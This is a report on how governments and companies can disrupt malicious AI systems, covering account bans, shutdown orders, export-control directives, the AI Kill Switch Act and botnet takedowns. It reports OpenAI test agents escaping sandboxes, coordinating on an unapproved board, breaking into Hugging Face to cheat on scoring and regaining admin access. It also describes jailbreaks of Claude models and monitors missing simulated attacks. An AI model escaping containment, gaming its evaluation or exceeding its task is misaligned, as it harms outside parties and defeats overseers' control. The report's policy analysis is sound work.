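# Government use of disruptive technical countermeasures against malicious AI systems

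## Malicious AI systems and the points at which they can be stopped

A disruptive measure against an AI system is a technical step that stops, slows or damages the system while it is working. Examples include cancelling a customer's access to a model, seizing the servers that run it, and corrupting the data it learns from. Governments already use similar measures against ordinary computer crime and foreign equipment. Police seize criminals' servers, courts let investigators delete hostile software from computers whose owners never knew it was there, and states have sabotaged each other's machinery. Whether such methods work against AI, and who may lawfully use them, became practical questions in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems began to do most of the work in real break-ins.

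A malicious AI system is one that is doing serious harm or that someone is using to do it. Nobody has to intend the harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Disruption acts on the AI system itself. This separates it from hardening, such as a bank repairing its software so that it is harder to rob, and from punishment, such as a prosecutor jailing a hacker, both of which may leave the system running.

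### What a running AI system consists of

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power, usually racks of specialised chips in a data centre, can run the model. Most users don't have a copy and instead send requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on machines it owns or rents and can refuse requests.

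Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and no single company can switch off these open-weight models. This helps both defenders and criminals, because no outside provider can refuse their requests when they run a model on their own machines. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, relied on this while investigating the July 2026 break-in at the company. Its staff first sent the intruders' commands to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines.

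A model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools and software that let it take many steps on its own, such as running commands on a computer. The software gives the model a goal, runs each command the model writes, and feeds back the result so the model can write the next one. The model and the agent software often come from different people. ARTEX, a free program that automates break-ins, contains no model. It connects to outside models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, citing Microsoft, reports that the user names the targets, "planner" and "worker" agents then work out and execute the attack, and a "reporter"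 agent writes up the results.

Agents also need accounts and passwords, some to get into victims' systems and others to use the model they run on. A hosted model normally answers only requests that carry a valid key, which is a long password tied to the account that pays for the use. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's security researchers found a campaign that used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys to steal.

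The last part is the network, which links the agent to its model, its operator and its victims. LameHug, malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 that Ukraine's computer emergency team exposed in July 2025, depended completely on its link to a model. The program carried no attack code, only descriptions of tasks in ordinary language. It sent these to an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, and the model wrote the commands. This account comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, an interview with two researchers at the American non-profit of that name. Although the model's weights were public, Hugging Face could have cut off access to the copy it hosted. The attackers would then have had to find another host or use a machine of their own.

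Every disruptive measure acts on at least one of five parts of an AI system: weights, computing power, agent software, accounts or network links. The most direct measures are locking up the weights, seizing machines, deleting software, cancelling keys and blocking traffic. Subtler measures act on the same parts. For example, text planted on a web page reaches an agent over the network and may divert it from its task, while altered training data affects the weights. The parts differ in how quickly an attacker can replace them. A thief with one stolen key can probably get another within days, whereas a developer that loses the only copy of a model's weights has to train the model again, though nobody can recall the weights once a second copy has been released.

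The parts of a malicious AI system that a government can reach depend on who holds them. It therefore helps to distinguish four targets: a company's model that a customer misuses, a system that offenders run themselves, an agent that nobody controls, and a rival state's AI project.

### A company's model in the hands of a customer

When an offender works through an account with an AI company, the company controls the model weights, the machines and the account, and it can watch what the customer does. The best-known example is a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic made public in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

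The group got past Claude's safety training by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders would have trouble checking it because most of the evidence is in the company's records. Having those records also put Anthropic in a strong position to act.

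Anthropic stopped the campaign without involving the courts or police. It banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and passed its findings to government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. The company also added filters to catch similar abuse. If the company had been unwilling to act, a government could have tried a shutdown order, which directs a company to slow, suspend or stop a model it runs. The attackers worked for a foreign state, but that made little difference to the remedy because the model they depended on belonged to an American company.

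Banned customers come back, or others take their place. One catalogue of threat research lists 37 separate GTG labels for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The number of labels doesn't measure how many groups returned after a ban, but with so many, it is hard to treat the 2025 case as a one-off. Banned offenders can also move to a provider with looser checks or run the system themselves.

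### Systems that offenders run for themselves

By late 2026 many had done so. On 1 December CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert to which Canada's cyber agency contributed. An agentic offensive framework is agent software for breaking into computer systems, and ARTEX is the most notorious. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued their own warnings within about a week of the alert.

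The American documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where other countries write AI. The term does not indicate how capable the software is. A Trump administration executive order prescribes it, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

According to CISA, the frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but with greater speed and scale. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Italy's cyber agency observed one system in which a coordinating agent assigned work to five others, which compromised large numbers of machines within hours. People still choose the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of the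 bureau's follow-up warning of 5 December. There is therefore still a human operator to look for, along with that operator's servers, accounts and habits.

Almost everything CISA recommends is hardening: taking systems off the open internet, fixing known flaws, requiring stronger logins, keeping logs where an intruder can't alter them, and rehearsing the response. These measures help a potential victim but don't stop the attacking system from trying its next target. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, goes slightly further. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* includes the measure of planting false credentials and tripwires where no honest user would go, partly to use up an agent's time and its limited attempts.

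Stopping the frameworks themselves is harder because they spread so easily. ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. ThreatRoundup notes that a later search of internet-scanning data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared in the data after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate security testers, but the figures are still decent evidence that withdrawing the original achieved little. The security firm Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services on 8,105 machines across the whole family of frameworks.

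Police already break up botnets of similar size, which are groups of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. Investigators who capture the operator's command servers may be able to silence the whole group. Thousands of separate ARTEX installations, however, have thousands of owners and no shared control point for shutting them all down.

The attackers do share suppliers. The FBI found that they mostly use Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and showed no visible resistance when the user described the job as security testing. British officials also mention open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. If an attacker relies on a reseller or a stolen key, a provider that notices and is willing to act can cut off access overnight. It can't do this to an attacker who runs downloaded weights on a rented server, so the authorities have to target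 the server. Many offenders who "run their own" AI run only the agent software and still depend on an AI company for the model. It is unclear how many do, but the number strongly affects how far account bans and shutdown orders will reach.

### An agent that nobody controls

A rogue AI acts outside the control of its developer and its users. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented example. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

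Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, and their main aim in breaking into Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but went ahead anyway.

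The attack's duration depends on whether one counts the approach through other parties' systems. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, includes that approach and lists about 17,600 separate actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production machines to 11–13 July.

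No single action stopped the attack. It began to wind down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, though Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many ended then. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, still without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when an alarm went off about agents attacking its own network, and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

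From then on, OpenAI could reach everything it needed to shut down. Its responders stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and cut the research machines' outgoing network access. By 23 July they had shut down work on the family of models mainly responsible and locked away its weights. Two days later OpenAI ended all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family and shut it down.

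The weeks before the attack show how partial measures can fail. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the test and to an earlier message board, and they advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the following day agents had built a new message board. The 5 July measures delayed the agents by about three days, because the same model then resumed the same kind of task. The earlier activity had also left behind key material, which agents running on a different OpenAI model found on 19 July and used to regain administrator access.

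All this happened inside a company that wanted it to stop. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If such an agent ran from copies of its weights on other people's computers, no single owner could cut off access to the weights, and stopping it would fall to whoever could find and reach the machines.

### A rival state's AI project

State hackers who use AI pose a different problem from a state that builds it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft has identified several Chinese and North Korean groups that use ARTEX. Hindustan Times reports in *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* that American officials suspect China-linked hackers of using it against an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database, an accusation China rejects. Because ARTEX is publicly available, the measures for systems that offenders run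 apply to these attacks, however serious they are.

A national AI project keeps its weights, chips and staff on its own territory and under its own government's protection, so outsiders have no account to ban and foreign court orders have no force. That leaves persuasion or sabotage, and some strategists have proposed spoiling a rival's training runs or damaging its hardware. The project may also have done no harm yet, so calling it "malicious" assumes part of what a government would have to show to justify an attack. An attack on a customer's account responds to something that has happened, while an attack on a rival's training run relies on a forecast of what the finished model would do or how its owners would use it.

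| Target | Who holds the parts | Measures that can reach it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model that a customer misuses | The company | Account bans, stricter filters, a shutdown order | The company has to notice, and the customer can go elsewhere |
| A system that offenders run for themselves | The offenders, their hosting firms, owners of hijacked computers, sometimes an AI company | Seizing servers, deleting software under a court order, cancelling stolen keys, decoys and planted text | Copies of the software and of open weights |
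| An agent that nobody controls | Its developer at first, possibly many strangers later | Stopping the runs and locking up the weights; if it has spread, takedowns, decoys and cutting network links | Late detection, and no single owner once copies are loose |
| A rival state's AI project | The state and its companies | Sabotage of training data, software, chips or power supply | Retaliation, doubtful legality and uncertain effect |

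## Ordering a company to switch off its model

A company that hosts its own model can stop it without finding or accessing anyone else's computer. To stop the model, a government therefore needs a legal way to make the company act and company staff who can act quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours the models were unavailable to everyone.

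### What the company turns off

A popular model runs as identical copies on many servers, and software in front of them passes each request to a free copy. Turning off one server achieves little, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The company has better control over who gets an answer. It can refuse a request, end a session, suspend an account or stop answering everybody. It can also slow the model down by capping each customer's requests or assigning it fewer chips. A filter can block only one kind of work, such as hunting for software flaws.

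Cutting off the model stops an agent from making new decisions, but the agent may already have logged in to other systems and started programs there that can keep running without it. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents complained to the others that a rival group's programs were still reporting in from Hugging Face's servers every few minutes and delaying its work. The group had ignored its requests to pause. Responders therefore also have to revoke the agent's passwords and keys and remove whatever it left running. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that does part of this by halting a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocking the agent's credentials.

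Stopping the lead agent may not stop the others. In a typical multi-agent system, a lead agent hands out tasks, but each helper is a separate run with its own instructions and may continue until it finishes. The July agents had no fixed leader. One told the rest to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, and they waited. Another had stopped over doubts about attacking an outside company, but resumed when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents' discoveries stayed on a shared message board, where any new agent could pick up the work. OpenAI is now building tools that halt tests across the whole company by workload, type of agent or task, so that responders don't have to find runs one at a time.

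### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI published its new shutdown procedure in August 2026. Monitoring software reads the agents' written reasoning and their actions, and when something worrying comes up, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, a change from June, when doubt did not lead staff to stop the tests after the alert.

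The two half-hours can add up to an hour, which is a long time when software can break into a network in under three hours. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their answers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

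A company can't begin a shutdown procedure until a person or program notices a problem. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the company had improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight from the same incident. In a test that Anthropic reported for its older model Claude Opus 4.6, monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

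Congress has had trouble checking any of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the work to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. OpenAI's answer became public on 2 September, though the reply from Casar (2026) dates it to 31 August. Casar called the answer insufficient because OpenAI had not handed over the logs of the attack, addressed reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, or said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. The 30-minute rule is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

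### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong filters against hacking work and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer filters and went only to trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable's filters. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

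Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the bypass opened the way to a cyber weapon. Anthropic described the bypass as a narrow trick that turned up a few minor, already known flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts.

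Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, it needed a government licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which draws on Bloomberg's coverage.

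The order formally restricted only foreigners' access. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and a billing address or internet location doesn't prove it. The only safe way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models remained available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that if every developer had to recall a product over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic later tried to reproduce the Amazon findings with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit,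 including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published no evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). If Anthropic's tests are right, the order hindered attackers very little, because they could do the same work with models that remained on sale.

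The suspension took Mythos away overnight from partners who had been using it defensively to find and fix weaknesses. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allied countries' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss", though nobody seems to have measured the damage. In a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) in August, senators raised commercial harm too, writing that a blacklisted Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. They warned that customers who fear sudden cut-offs may move to Chinese models. They also cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model in July, but Hugging Face had used it because of safety filters, not the suspension.

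Lutnick withdrew the order in stages. On 26 June he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June he removed the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to customers the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and deal with security problems proactively, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and computing power for their research. A new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

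With one letter, the government had two leading models withdrawn worldwide in an evening. This was exceptionally fast, but it was a very crude way to deal with a particular danger, and the government had to stretch a law written for something else to do it.

### Which existing laws could support such an order

#### Export controls

The June letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, without public rulemaking, that it now needs a licence for a given export. The department regularly sends such notices to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking machines to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never used one to bar all foreigners worldwide from a product.

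Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for the rule, because the rule also applied to Canadians.

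The larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the weights never leave the company's servers. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and so suggests that existing controls don't cover it.

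The government could reply that access to a model may leak some of the technology itself, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from one to something like its source code. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a total ban only if the company's filters could not be trusted.

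Procedure is another weak point. Four House members from both parties asked in a letter whether the department had met the 2018 act's requirements for consultation and public notice on interim controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not carried out a review and said that "is informed" letters didn't require one. No judge has settled any of these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

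Even if the government had won, export law would be a poor general tool for shutting down models, because it concerns foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, every American customer would have kept access to Fable, including any criminals among them. And when an agent is out of control inside a company's own American data centre, arguably nothing has been exported.

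#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a president could plausibly use the act to forbid an AI company from serving a named foreign hacking group. Using it to shut a model down for everyone would be much harder. Congress has barred the president from using the act to control "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. An existing emergency order addresses foreign threats to American communications technology, but the Harvard essay points out that its purpose was to control imports.

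#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A creative lawyer might argue that the government could use the act to allocate a data centre's chips away from a dangerous model. But Congress wrote the act mainly to get goods produced. It also requires special findings about scarcity and defence needs before the president can use the allocation power to control the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. Taking chips away from a model to stop it would be a new use of the act, and the company would have a reasonable case against it.

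#### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 is the oldest of the four powers and on its face the most drastic. It lets the president close or take over radio stations in a war or other national emergency. Congress extended it to wire communications in 1942, but the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war before using it on them. Internet cables may well count as wire facilities. It is more doubtful that a data centre running a model would, since it mainly computes rather than carries messages. A criminal's misuse of a chatbot would hardly amount to a threat of war, although a hostile state's attack might. The government would also owe the owners compensation.

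#### Voluntary cooperation, with a threat behind it

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed a milder measure, Executive Order 14409. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary scheme under which developers show the government powerful models before release. The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days. The order disclaims any power to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

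The June letter then imposed a licence requirement anyway, through export law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary path. Some have responded by cooperating. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Courts have very little to review when the government acts through a request like this.

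### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create the missing power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), listed as H.R. 9917, would apply to AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use don't count. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

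Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The bill would also require the department to consider a series of milder steps when there is credible evidence of danger. A company might first slow the model or give it less computing power, then disable one capability, then suspend the whole system, and it might move customers who depend on the model to a backup or an older version. No comparable series of steps existed in June. The department would have to weigh the risk that a measure disrupts critical infrastructure.

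An emergency order requires more than a risk. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The bill recognises four kinds of incident, all of them outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
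- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last item is very broad. Agents often cheat on tasks in ways their developers never wanted, and on a literal reading it could cover every such case. But the list fits deliberate crime badly. In the 2025 spying campaign, Claude closely followed the hackers' wishes, so the campaign would probably have qualified only if the damage had passed $100 million or officials had treated the hackers' goal as one Anthropic did not intend.

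A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and warn users where practicable. CISA then checks that the company has complied, and the department reports to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If five days pass without an answer, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

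These are improvements on the June letter, which stated no standard, set out no escalating steps and offered no route of appeal of its own. It is less certain that they would allow a quick response, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted.

#### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

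Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for that attack. Even if the bill had already been law, it might not have applied to the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two gaps in the bill: OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, and the break-in began inside a structured test.

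The first gap may be smaller than it looks. Under the bill, a company must offer a system to others to be covered, and OpenAI would meet that requirement through its public models. Whether a system is covered depends only on its training cost, so an unreleased model that cost more than $100 million to train could qualify. The unreleased model plausibly cost that much, since OpenAI compares it in scale to its GPT‑5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol itself also took a smaller part in the attack.

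The testing exemption is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, which is structured testing by any ordinary meaning. A government lawyer could argue that the test covered only the sandbox, not Hugging Face's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, helps that argument because it requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good reply. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence saying that the exemption doesn't cover tests that affect outsiders' systems.

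An order would still have come too late to stop the attack, because nobody knew the agents were OpenAI's until a week after it ended. An order might have helped with the clean-up, though. OpenAI at first missed a leftover version of the model, which a CISA inspection might have found sooner.

#### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January; otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it. His chances may improve in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. But President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation. In September the Senate blocked a related bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican,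 that would have required developers to install a shutdown mechanism.

Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature because AI systems don't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July agents did seize computers, though OpenAI stopped them once it looked. Gates is right that monitoring comes first in practice, but somebody also needs the authority to act on the results.

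### Europe, China and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it.

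Article 93 is broader than the American bill in that it doesn't depend on a list of incidents. But it only governs access to the European market, so it can remove a model from sale in Europe while the same model keeps running in Texas. It is also hard to apply to models that were never on sale. OpenAI says the model behind the July attack was internal and never placed on the market, and it is unsettled whether even the act's reporting duties apply to such a model.

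China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. For services based abroad, the internet regulator can have other agencies block them by technical means. Regulators can use these powers when a service breaches Chinese law, especially the law on content. The powers are therefore broad, but Beijing did not design them for runaway agents.

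Britain would probably have to improvise, because its AI Security Institute tests models in cooperation with companies and cannot order them to stop. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities when there is a threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Such regulations need Parliament's approval within seven days and lapse within 30. Ministers could perhaps use them to stop a model that runs in a British data centre. Most leading models run elsewhere, and to stop one of those Britain would need the cooperation of the company or the US government.

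### Copies that no order reaches

All these powers depend on a company that runs the model and can be found, fined or prosecuted. They can't stop other people from running stolen or published copies of the weights. Even if Commerce's June directive had closed Fable permanently, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 would still have had a model that wrote the same exploit in Anthropic's tests.

The AI Kill Switch Act barely addresses open-weight models. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, so a developer that only publishes weights may fall outside it. CISA would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, but new definitions wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A government could order large cloud firms, one at a time, to stop hosting a dangerous open model. That would inconvenience attackers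 who rent a ready-made service but do little about those who run the model themselves.

Controls built into AI chips might offer a way round this problem. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid authorisation, so that withdrawing the authorisation would stop any model running on them. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against tampering, and that countries would have to agree to build it into all advanced chips. Chips already in use would presumably keep running without authorisation, so somebody would still have to find and gain access to the machine to stop a copy running on one of them.

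## Seizing servers and removing hostile software from other people's computers

When a harmful program runs on thousands of machines that belong to different people, no single company can turn it off. Police have dealt with this problem in botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, since at least 2011. They seize the servers that control the computers, or use the criminals' own command system to send the computers a stop instruction. These operations, called takedowns, are the closest precedent for stopping AI systems that offenders run themselves.

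### How the FBI took over Qakbot

Qakbot was malicious software, or malware, that spread mainly through spam email. Its operators sold access to the infected computers to ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. Records on one of the operators' own machines showed that they received fees from ransoms totaling about $58 million between October 2021 and April 2023. In its August 2023 warrant application, published by the US Department of Justice (2023), the FBI counted roughly 700,000 infected computers worldwide, about 200,000 of them in the United States.

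The botnet had three layers of servers. Tier 1 was made up of victims' computers where the operators had installed an extra module, the "supernode". These machines passed encrypted messages up to Tier 2 and on to the Tier 3 server, which controlled the botnet. The operators rented the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers outside the United States. Every infected computer held a list of 10 to 20 Tier 1 machines and tried to contact them every one to four minutes.

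This design hid the operators, but whoever controlled Tier 1 also controlled the instructions that reached everyone else. The FBI had got into the operators' computers and knew the encryption keys, so it could send commands that the malware would accept. It planned four steps:

1. Identify the victims' computers that were currently serving as Tier 1.
2. Use Qakbot's own commands to make each of them replace the supernode module with one the FBI had written. The new module had a different encryption key, which locked the operators out.
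3. Tell the Tier 1 machines to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of Tier 2.
4. Wait for the infected computers to check in, then have the FBI server tell each one to download a second file, which cut its link to the botnet.

A computer that was switched on would normally receive the instruction within minutes. The FBI asked for 14 days, presumably to reach machines that were off or disconnected.

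The FBI called the second file the "Qakbot Uninstaller", but it left in place any ransomware or password-stealing program already installed through Qakbot. The FBI server collected only the internet addresses and routing information needed to notify victims, not the contents of their computers. The warrant covered only computers in the United States, although the FBI expected infected machines worldwide to download the file.

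### Other ways of giving the order

Computers infected with Qakbot regularly connected to a server for instructions, so the FBI could wait for them to connect. In April 2021, it had to connect to the victims' machines itself. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server remotely. The FBI connected to hundreds of these servers and sent a command through each web shell to delete it. Iftimie (2021), in *No Server Left Behind*, thought this was the first time the Justice Department had used criminal law to enter victims' systems on a wide scale. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in, so the hackers could return to any server whose owner had not installed Microsoft's fix.

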